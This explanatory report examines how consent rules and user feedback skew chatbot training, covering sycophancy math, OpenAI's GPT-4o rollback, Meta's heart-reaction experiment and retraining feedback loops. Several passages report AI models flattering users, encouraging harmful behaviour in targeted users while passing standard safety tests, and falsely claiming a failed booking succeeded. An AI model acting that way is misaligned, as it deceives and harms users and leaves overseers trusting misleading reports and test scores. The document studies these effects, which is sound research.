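Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.1. With equal groups, the flattering answer scores 0.20 points lower than the frank one. Dividing −0.20 by 0.1 gives −2.0, and e^−2.0 is about 0.13, so the tuned model gives about 0.13 flattering answers for every frank one, or about 12% of the total. When group A supplies only a quarter of the comparisons, the flattering answer scores 0.30 points higher, so the model gives about 20 flattering answers for every frank one, or 95% of the total.

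| Group A's share of the comparisons | Comparisons that flattery wins | Flattery's lead in score | Flattering answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 46% | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 57.5% | +0.30 | 95% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the tuned model would reproduce people's choices and flatter 45% or 57.5% of the time. The lower weight raises those odds to the tenth power.

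The 46% row matches the earlier example of 1,000 users, where tying saved history to training under an opt-out raised the share of people who wanted history from 50% to 54%. If those people were group B, flattery would nearly double, from 12% to 23% of answers. Under the tied opt-in, their share rose to 83%, well past the turning point.

There is no evidence that people who want saved history like flattery more than others do. They might prefer frank answers, in which case tying consent to saved history would make the model franker. If both groups wanted the same answers, leaving out half the users would not change the scores.

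The calculation also assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum and that the original model has no preference between the answers. If the original model flattered only 1% of the time, the same lead of 0.30 points would raise that to about 17%.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that tuning makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

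The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic when the reward model gave higher scores to agreement, and less sycophantic when it gave higher scores to correction. Tuning can therefore amplify a reward model's good judgements as well as its bad ones.

### What happened when OpenAI trained on thumbs

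The best-known case of user feedback changing a chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably made the problem worse.

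OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not publish a test of the thumbs signal alone, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal. OpenAI also did not say who gave the ratings. People who rarely press the buttons might have judged the model differently, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that they would have.

OpenAI's checks before release also depended partly on users' approval. In a trial, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. A company that trains on users' approval and then uses approval to check the result can easily miss sycophancy.

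### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta ran a better-controlled test using heart reactions, which users of its Meta AI chatbot can give by holding down on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then tuned three versions of a Llama model, varying only how much the predicted hearts counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

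| Hearts' share of the total reward weight | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 9% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 23% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The tuned models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The most strongly tuned version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

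Because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, this is strong evidence that the feedback caused the changes. In Han and colleagues' results, the version with the 28% increase in hearts was 16% less helpful and somewhat less safe, although they write that it maintained helpfulness and safety. The increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280.

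Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the signal comes from a small and unusual share of conversations. Hearts were most common when people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. After tuning, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But some of the repeated goodbyes were replies to gibberish, which suggests that habits learned from affectionate chats can spread to other conversations. The experiment does not show whether a more typical sample of users would have produced a different tone, because each of the three versions used either the same data or none of it.

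### How much users' feedback can teach

Many users comment on an answer in their next message, for example by asking for labels on a chart, without pressing a feedback button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this implicit feedback in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Such feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in long conversations, and most of it was negative.

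Users' praise was a poor guide to good answers. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M, users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules. A company that simply rewarded praised answers could therefore weaken its model's safety rules. That risk depends on whose conversations are in the data, since a service that attracts more people who make such requests will also record more of their praise.

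Complaints were more useful, but not reliably so. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model to rewrite criticised answers in line with the complaint, then trained a model on the rewrites. This improved performance on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is partly to blame. They inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without feedback describing the problem. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. A larger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. Feedback from real conversations also helped, but human checks agreed only weakly with the automated judgements of whether those complaints had been resolved.

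They then looked at real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. An AI judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Researchers who rely on such judges could easily conclude, wrongly, that user feedback is worthless.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to identify which of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It selected 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with most of the verdicts in a sample. The other complaints were more personal. For instance, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and only later mention that it should be vegan. If a company trained its chatbot on that complaint without the context, the chatbot might give vegan recipes to people who had asked for any pasta dish.

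A skewed sample of conversations should affect a model's tone, answer length and taste more than its factual accuracy. If a user points out that some code deletes the wrong files, the correction is useful whoever makes it, but the usefulness of complaints that an answer is too blunt depends on how many other people would have found it blunt. A skewed sample can still leave out reports of errors that only certain people would notice.

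User votes are also noisy. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that the style and speed of answers may influence votes separately from their content. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tests a method that estimates how attentively each user compares answers and keeps the most attentive 80%. This may remove careless votes, but it also selects among users again, and those it drops may have different tastes.

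### When a model treats groups differently

A reward model averages the preferences of two groups of users only if it can't distinguish the groups. If the conversation reveals which group a user belongs to, a model can learn to be frank with one group and flattering with the other.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated a harmful version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from another model that played the users. In one setting, these simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but "gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging what they already wanted to do.

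Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a separate setting where all users were gameable, it learned to claim it had booked a trip when the booking had failed, because users gave better ratings if they didn't hear about the error.

These results show that a group of users can strongly affect how a model treats people like them, even when the group is too small to affect the model's average behaviour. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. The results don't show how often real chatbots behave this way, because the ratings were artificial and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble.

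If people who discuss an illness refuse to let their conversations be used for training, or use temporary chats, the company collects little feedback on how its chatbot talks to sick people. The model could then respond to them based on what it learned from other users, who may want more cheerfulness and less detail. No experiment seems to have tested this.

### Different raters, different models

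For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded both the ratings of chatbot answers and who gave them. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers, then continued the conversation with the model they liked best.

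The models' rankings depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. One model did very well in conversations about controversial issues but not when people could discuss anything.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups at random, found each group's favourite model, and calculated how well it suited other people. Groups of only American men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the population on average than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not white.

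No sample could have satisfied everyone. American participants picked even the most popular model as their favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it with three others. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that one default personality "can't capture every preference" among ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week.

The participants in PRISM chose among finished models, so the study didn't show whether training on their judgements would have produced different ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated answers from the same set of gender-related prompts, so differences in topic could not explain the results. The researchers used DPO to tune seven models separately on equal numbers of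 ratings from contrasting groups.

Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness, on a 100-point scale, than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models tuned on white participants' ratings and those tuned on Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points on the same measure. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. An AI judge gave these scores, so they also depend on how that judge assesses toxicity and emotional awareness.

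These differences are much smaller than the jump from 12% to 95% in the frank-or-flattering example, even though each model learned from only one side of a contrast. A consent rule usually changes the mix of groups less than training on one side alone does. If the effect grew in proportion to the change in the mix, moving a quarter of the data from one group to another would shift the scores by about one point. But these groups were not selected for wanting different answers, and a feature that attracted people who strongly prefer flattery could have a larger effect.

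How the ratings were used mattered more than who gave them. When raters disagreed, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untuned model, while keeping only the majority's verdict reduced it by 15.8. A developer could collect a representative sample and still lose minority views by keeping only the majority's verdict.

### Two separate causes

A company could get a sycophantic model even if every user allowed training. Suppose group A makes up 30% of all users and everyone's choices count equally. Users then prefer the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons. With the same penalty weight, a model that flattered half the time before tuning would flatter 88% of the time afterwards. Better sampling cannot help, because the data already represent everyone accurately. The model becomes sycophantic because people reward answers that please them at the time, which may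 not be the answers that serve them best.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent ratings. They reason that someone who asks a question based on a false belief will probably prefer an answer that shares it, whereas a hired rater may not hold that belief. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture, but it would apply to chatbot users whether or not the sample is skewed.

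Selection causes a different problem, because it changes whose approval the model is trained on. In the original example, equal groups produce a mostly frank model, and leaving out much of group A makes it mostly flattering. A company could fix that by restoring the balance between the groups, but that would not stop a model from telling people what they want to hear.

The GPT-4o episode and most of Meta's results are evidence of the problem with approval itself. PRISM and the experiment by Ali, Zhao and colleagues are evidence that the choice of raters matters, but those researchers chose or compared groups by nationality, politics, gender and ethnicity. None of this work compares people who allow training with people who refuse it.

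No published study appears to isolate selection by consent. The closest is probably *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which examines the bias that arises when only some users leave ratings. It simulates that bias in a public dataset and tests ways to recover the true average quality of a model's answers. It does not train a chatbot on the biased data, and leaving no rating is different from refusing permission.

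Researchers could study consent directly by paying volunteers to compare chatbot answers, then asking whether they would let a company train on their chats in return for saved history. They could tune one model on everyone's choices and another only on the choices of those who said yes, using the same number of comparisons for each. Any consistent difference would come from selection. The experiment would probably underestimate the effect, because the most privacy-conscious people would not volunteer for the research.

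### How much users' chats count in training

Companies can object that users' chats are only a small part of what shapes a model, so it matters less whose chats they are. They also train on judgements from paid raters, synthetic data from other models, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. OpenAI uses many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

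This works well when the other data clearly favour one kind of answer. Suppose users make a tenth of all comparisons and paid raters make the rest, and the raters pick the flattering answer only 30% of the time. After tuning with a penalty weight of 0.1, less than 0.1% of the model's answers are flattering, whether group A makes half of the users' choices or a quarter.

But if the paid raters are evenly split, the users decide the outcome. Flattery then makes up 45% of answers when group A supplies half of the users' choices, and 57% when it supplies a quarter. A small amount of user data therefore matters most on questions that the other data leave open. For example, testing whether code runs doesn't show how warmly a chatbot should greet a lonely person.

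The experiments also suggest that diluting a skewed signal does not always remove its effect. In Meta's study, predicted hearts made up only 9% of the reward weight for the milder version of the model, but they still changed its tone and made it say goodbye nearly three times as often. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into their training, up to 75% of the total, and harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The added data did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could have falsely reassured a developer.

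User data can also matter by improving a product. GitHub, for example, claims that its suggestions got better after it trained on employees' use of Copilot. A company that says it needs users' chats to improve its models would find it hard to argue that those chats have almost no influence. Both could be true if the chats help with accuracy and other signals control the tone, but the company would have to show that.

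Public disclosures do not settle how a skewed sample of conversations changes a model's behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. OpenAI and Meta state in their summaries that they trained on user data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has collected 80 of these summaries for *GPAI Training Transparency* and found vague and incomplete information. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also criticises unclear wording, such as references to "some data".

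California has required similar disclosures since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies gave only general descriptions, without details of particular datasets, which companies regard as commercially sensitive.

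Even a precise count of chats would not be enough to judge their influence. In Meta's experiment, the two tuned versions used the same heart reactions, but helpfulness fell by 4% in one and 16% in the other because Meta gave the reactions different weights. Outsiders would need to know the weight, which stages of training used the chats, and what other data covered the same kinds of question.

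## Does the skew grow as models are retrained on new conversations?

The skew grows if the people a model serves badly also become less likely to supply data for the next one. Researchers have proved that the skew can grow this way under certain conditions, and they have reproduced the effect in simulations. No published study appears to have tested whether it happens in a commercial chatbot over several rounds of training.

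### A group that shrinks each round

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. The model gives some users better answers than others.
2. Users who get worse answers leave, refuse training or say less.
3. The next dataset holds fewer of their chats.
4. The next model fits them worse, and the loop starts again.

The nurse could take part in this loop without changing any setting. If the chatbot answers questions about her illness with empty cheerfulness, she may stop asking them. Her training switch would stay on, but the company would no longer learn how she wants a chatbot to talk about illness.

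Some evidence supports the second step. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites research in which people used a language model less after seeing it make mistakes. But dissatisfied users may supply more feedback before they stop using the model, because they have more to complain about.

Suppose a group supplies 25% of the data, and in each round 80% of its members keep sharing, against 90% of everyone else. The ratio of its data to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and shrinks by a factor of 0.8/0.9 every round, so:

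group's share after t rounds = 1 / (1 + 3 × (0.9/0.8)^t)

The table also covers a company that takes half of each round's data from a representative sample, in which the group still makes up 25%.

| Rounds | Users' chats only | Half from a representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 17.2% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 14.0% |

The representative sample halves the loss in every round and keeps the group's share above 12.5%. The sample alone doesn't stop people from leaving, though a model that fits them better might.

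These figures show the group's share of the data declining steadily because they assume that both sharing rates stay constant. In a feedback loop, the group's sharing rate would also fall as the model got worse for the group. If that rate fell by one percentage point for each point of share the group had lost, the group would supply 11.9% of the data after five rounds, compared with 15.6% at constant rates.

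New users counteract the skew. Suppose the rates stay constant and people keep joining at a steady pace, a quarter of them from the group. Members of the group then share for five rounds on average and everyone else for ten, so the group's share settles at 14.3%. A constant difference in sharing rates therefore produces a limited skew as long as newcomers keep arriving. The skew keeps growing only if the difference widens or people from the group stop joining.

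### When worse answers drive people away

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when the difference widens. In their model, each group changes in size according to a simple rule:

users next round = users now × proportion who stay + new users

The proportion of a group's users who stay falls as the model's errors for that group rise. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that even a perfectly fair starting point is unstable if a small change in the mix of users makes the model much worse for one group and people readily leave when that happens.

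One of their examples fits the choice between frank and flattering answers. A model must output a single number for two equal groups, one of which wants −1 (frank) and the other +1 (flattering). Each group's error is the squared distance between the model's number and the one the group wants. The model minimises the average error, so it outputs 0, and about 37% of each group stays. If the flattery group happens to grow to 55% of the data, the output moves to 0.1. Then 44% of the flattery group stays, against 30% of the frank group, and the imbalance grows until the model suits only one group.

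This result depends on the chatbot having to give everyone the same answer. If it could tell the groups apart, a change in their mix would do less harm.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, with two groups of equal size. It was accurate for both at first, but random fluctuations gave one group a slight advantage. After 500 rounds, the other group supplied almost no data. In most runs, accuracy for that group fell sharply only after about 300 rounds, far more than any chatbot has gone through. A group that gets poor answers from the start could shrink much sooner.

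The researchers then combined an experiment on real people with a simulation. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets in different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in one of the two dialects with a system's help. The workers rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over repeated rounds. Compared with ordinary training, a robust method that concentrates on the examples the model handles worst raised the median satisfaction of minority-dialect users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the proportion who stayed from 70% to 85%.

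The workers may not have spoken the dialect they typed, and none of them came back for a second round. People may also refuse training for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the same kind of model to cases where people stay or leave for other reasons, such as whether a lender approves their loan. A chatbot user might love the answers but refuse training after learning that contractors read chats, and improving the model would not bring back that user's data.

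### When retraining settles down

A feedback loop doesn't have to run away. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that change the data they later learn from. A bank, for example, may charge a customer more interest because it predicts a default, which makes a default more likely. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if three conditions hold:

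- the training error changes smoothly as the model or the data change (β measures how sharply it can change);
- the error has one clear minimum and rises steeply around it (γ measures how steeply);
- the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model (ε measures the reaction, and must be smaller than γ/β).

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

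If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data always contradict the latest prediction, so the model alternates between two answers forever. A chatbot company could end up in a similar cycle if users complained that short answers were curt and long ones rambled, and the company overcorrected each time.

Large language models don't meet the second condition, because their training error has many minima. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that the guarantee no longer holds if any condition fails, though retraining may still settle in practice. The theory also assumes that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data. That is doubtful for consent, since a user who switched training off may never open the setting again, even if the company restores the model they liked.

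A stable model is not necessarily good for everybody. If a chatbot has driven away everyone who wants frank answers, retraining it on the remaining users may reproduce the same flattering model. The company would see steady results and satisfied users. In this theory, even the best possible model is best only for the data that results from its own use, so a model can score well by losing the people it serves badly.

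### When a model learns from its own answers

Part of every chat is the model's own writing, so a company that trains on whole conversations also trains on its earlier model's habits. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, examined how this affects bias. Each round of their process adds m examples from people and k examples with labels or text from the latest model. If one round of training adds a bias of at most δ, and that error doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total added bias can never exceed:

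((m + k) / m) × δ

With δ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points if people supply half of the new data and 10 points if they supply a fifth. If they supply 1%, the limit is 200 points, which doesn't constrain the skew because it can't exceed 100 points anyway.

The size of δ depends largely on whether the model reproduces the variety in its data. If two-thirds of the letters in a dataset are warm and the rest are stiff, a model that writes warm letters two-thirds of the time keeps that ratio, while a model that always chooses the most common style adds only warm letters to the next dataset.

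Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly followed this pattern. When an image classifier started with data that was 50% dogs, its overprediction of dogs grew by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. But for a set of activities in which about 70% of the images showed women, another model initially predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rose to 95% or 97%, depending on how much of the new data the model had labelled.

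They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on completing sentences. When it sampled words at random according to their probability, leaving out the least likely, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the formula's limit. Toxicity hardly changed under sampling and fell by about three points under search, so not every unwanted trait grows.

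Preference tuning probably makes a chatbot more like the unstable models, because it trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers rather than to reproduce the data faithfully. Taori and Hashimoto did not test this. They also kept the mix of prompts fixed, so their results cover a model's influence on its own data but not changes in who uses it.

### When users pick which answers survive

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues added human choice to the retraining loop. In their setup, a model produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. They prove that if this continues without outside data, the model's output converges on whatever users rate highest and loses everything else.

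When each user chooses from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of this process have the same effect as one round of preference tuning with a penalty weight of 1/t. In the earlier example, where flattery led by 0.30 points and the original model flattered half the time, flattery would make up 57% of answers after one round, 82% after five and 95% after ten. This would happen even if nobody left or refused training. If the people who want frankness also drop out, flattery's lead grows, and the model reaches the same share of flattering answers in fewer rounds.

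Outside data can limit the drift. Ferbach and colleagues' equations imply that if users choose between two answers and their picks make up a third of each round's data, no answer can ever become more than twice as common as it was originally. In their image experiments, a program that stood in for users picked the pictures it could classify most confidently. It wasn't told to favour any subject, but the mix of subjects became steadily more uneven over ten rounds. The mix stayed roughly even when real pictures were kept in the data.

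These proofs assume that people's tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without outside data, an answer with a large enough early advantage takes over and users come to prefer it, but with enough outside data, the model and its users settle into the same balance wherever they start. Wei, Xie and colleagues tested the theory on image models and GPT-2, using simulated preferences.

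Commercial models may also learn from one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that when models do this, more selection by people can make them fit human preferences worse, whereas it always improves the fit of an isolated model. A company therefore can't assume that collecting more user choices will correct the skew.

### A year of nightly lessons

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes the longest simulation of this kind. Kongsilp had small language models complete shopping and customer service tasks for simulated users by day, and retrained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. There were 127 separate runs, the longest of which covered a year.

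Models that judged their own work improved at first, then got worse. One version of a separate program that read users' reactions did badly because it counted polite thanks as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the model learned from such thanks on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models that learned from more failures tended to end up worse (correlation −0.81).

A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of the models that judged themselves. The lessons were still accurate, but there were too few of them. In the customer service tasks, users could not see whether the model had done the job, and 80% of the lessons came from tasks where it had failed and users had thanked it anyway.

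This matters for consent because refusals affect both how much a model learns from users and how accurately it learns. If blunt users are more likely to refuse training, polite thanks will make up a larger share of the data the company keeps. Nobody has shown that blunt users refuse more often, and commercial models are far larger than Kongsilp's, so they may not behave the same way.

### What real chat logs show

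Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for signs of a feedback loop in actual conversations. They worry that people tell a chatbot what they believe, the next model learns it, and users then take the model's agreement as independent confirmation. They prove that a group can become certain of something false this way if the users and the model trust each other enough. In a simulation with 100 AI agents and one AI authority, opinions on four political and social topics all converged near one extreme.

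The researchers then measured the variety of ideas in WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test, although the result for one update depended on which measure they used. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six estimates pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

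These observations of what people wrote don't show that the new models had learned the narrower ideas from users. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early and do not know why the drops occurred.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with six months of conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat heavily overrepresents expert users. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' assumption that WildChat is free of self-selection. Requests to generate text also rose from 23% to 55% of WildChat tasks over the study period. A change that large could alter the variety of ideas without any feedback loop, although a gradual change would not easily explain a sudden turn on the day of an update.

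Hicke and Tomlinson also found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits. The population changed about three times as much, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot quickly changes each person's tastes. It also makes selection more important, because the data can shift substantially even if existing users keep the same habits.

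People who stay with a chatbot also start out different from those who leave. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) finds in chat logs that people who phrase their first few requests in more varied ways go on to use the chatbot for longer. A company that retrains on long-standing users' conversations therefore gets less data from people who try one approach and give up.

The evidence that users and chatbots influence each other is better within a single conversation. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), when a chatbot was more sycophantic, the human user was slightly more sycophantic in the next turn, and the reverse was also true. With simulated users, more sycophancy from the user predicted less from the chatbot. Simulations that use AI in place of people, including those by Qiu and colleagues and Kongsilp, may therefore get the direction of some effects wrong.

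### How tied consent changes the loop

Tying a feature to training can slow the loss of data from reluctant users or speed it up. In the first example, 80% of the group kept sharing each round. If fear of losing saved chats raised that to 88%, the group would supply 23.0% of the data after five rounds, compared with 15.6% without the tie. But if the tie annoyed so many people into switching chatbots that only 70% kept sharing each round, the group's share would fall to 8.7%.

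Which effect is larger probably depends on how long people have used the product. The nurse stays because she has months of letters to lose. Someone who faces the same condition on the first day has nothing to lose yet and can easily try a rival. Tying consent to features would then keep existing users but deter new ones, and Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that new users change the data most.

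Reluctant users who stay may also say less, which the company's count of consenting accounts would not show.

Satisfied users can also start the loop. If training on the chats of people who want saved history makes that feature better, more such people will join. In the earlier example, where opting out of training also meant losing saved history, they made up 54% of the data. If their numbers grew by 10% a round and everyone else's stayed the same, they would make up 65% after five rounds. If, hypothetically, these were also the people who preferred flattery, the share of flattering answers after tuning would rise from 23% to 75%.

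### What slows the loop

Adding fresh data from outside the loop has the strongest support as a way to limit the drift, since it does so in nearly all of the theoretical work. The data must come from people whom the chatbot has not already selected, and there must be enough data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that a small amount of real data did not protect an image model when someone deliberately distorted the data selection.

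Keeping old data also helps. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) cites a proof, for a simple statistical model, that errors stay bounded if developers keep the original dataset and add each new one to it. In the 25% example, a company that trained on equal amounts from every round so far would still get 20.1% of its data from the shrinking group after five rounds. But old chats are personal data, and a company that deletes them on schedule or when users ask loses some of this protection.

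A company can also limit how much of its model's own output it reuses in training. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked machine translations because they worried that their system would learn from them.

Testing each retrained model on the same questions makes drift visible. Kongsilp found the later decline by testing every model on tasks it had never trained on. The questions should come from a broad range of people, because if a company tests a new model only on its current users, people who have left will be missing from both the test and the training data.

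A developer's rules can keep some behaviour steady no matter who supplies the data. A company might require its chatbot to correct factual mistakes even when users reward agreement. Such a rule has to influence training directly, because the reward model can drift too. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) argues that one kind of failure occurs because training ignores how the chatbot's answers will change the next reward model, and proposes a penalty to prevent it.

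The skew's growth also depends on the pace of development. Anthropic's 2025 models took up to two years to develop, so five complete generations could take most of a decade if each began after the last was finished. Smaller updates come much more often, but OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, before the loop could complete one round.

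## How can consent be separated from features, and the skew corrected?

A company can separate consent from features by asking about training in a separate question and keeping every other function the same whatever the user answers. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT's history since 2024. Correcting the skew is harder, because statistical weighting can restore the balance between groups of users but can't show what people who refused would have preferred. A company therefore also needs some evidence from them.

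### Separate switches

An assistant like Gemini can do at least three things with a chat: store it so the user can reopen it, use it to personalise later answers, and train future models on it. If each had its own switch, the nurse could keep her letters and let the assistant remember that she likes a warm tone, without allowing training.

Under European law, separate switches for saved history and training remove the two worst defects of a single switch. A single switch makes a feature depend on consent it doesn't need, and it uses one answer for several purposes. A company that relies on consent must also leave the training switch off by default. A note beside that switch should say that refusing does not affect saved history.

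A company that unties consent from a feature loses the permissions that people gave only to keep the feature. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, untying saved history cuts the number who allow training from about 448 to 155 under an opt-in, but only from 883 to 810 under an opt-out. If real users behave similarly, companies would lose the most permissions where the law requires an opt-in, which is also where the tie is hardest to defend. Users would spend a few more seconds in the settings.

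### An active choice with equal buttons

Separate switches don't help people who never open the settings. An active choice shows every user "allow" and "don't allow" options in the same size and colour, with neither preselected. The company treats closing the window as a refusal. This avoids pre-ticked consent and meets California's rule that refusing must be no harder than accepting.

How much data companies would lose is uncertain. If chatbot users answered as people did on the neutral cookie banner, about 65% would allow training, which is probably less than the share who leave a switch on when it is pre-set. Equal buttons also don't help people who misunderstand training or see no point in refusing.

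A company could undo much of the benefit by asking again until people give in. Under EU governments' October 2026 negotiating position on cookies, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The rule is not yet law and would not cover chatbot training, but a developer could adopt the same interval.

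### Permission for each conversation

Someone who allows training in January can't know what she will tell the chatbot in June. If the company instead asks for consent at the end of each conversation, she can decide knowing what she said. A clear "yes" could also provide the explicit consent that European law requires for training on a chat about her diagnosis.

The drawback of asking in every chat is the time it takes. If each request took about seven seconds, as a neutral cookie banner does, someone who started five chats a day would spend three and a half hours a year answering. Most people would probably stop reading the question long before then.

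ShareLM, a browser extension for donating chats to researchers, takes much less effort. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) explains that after a user accepts the terms, the extension records their chats on supported sites, including ChatGPT. A banner shows that it is recording and has a button to pause it. Each chat stays on the user's computer for 24 hours, and the user can delete it before the extension uploads it for publication. Ten people tested the extension and rated their first experience 4.7 out of 5 on average. Half used its pop-up window to rate or delete conversations.

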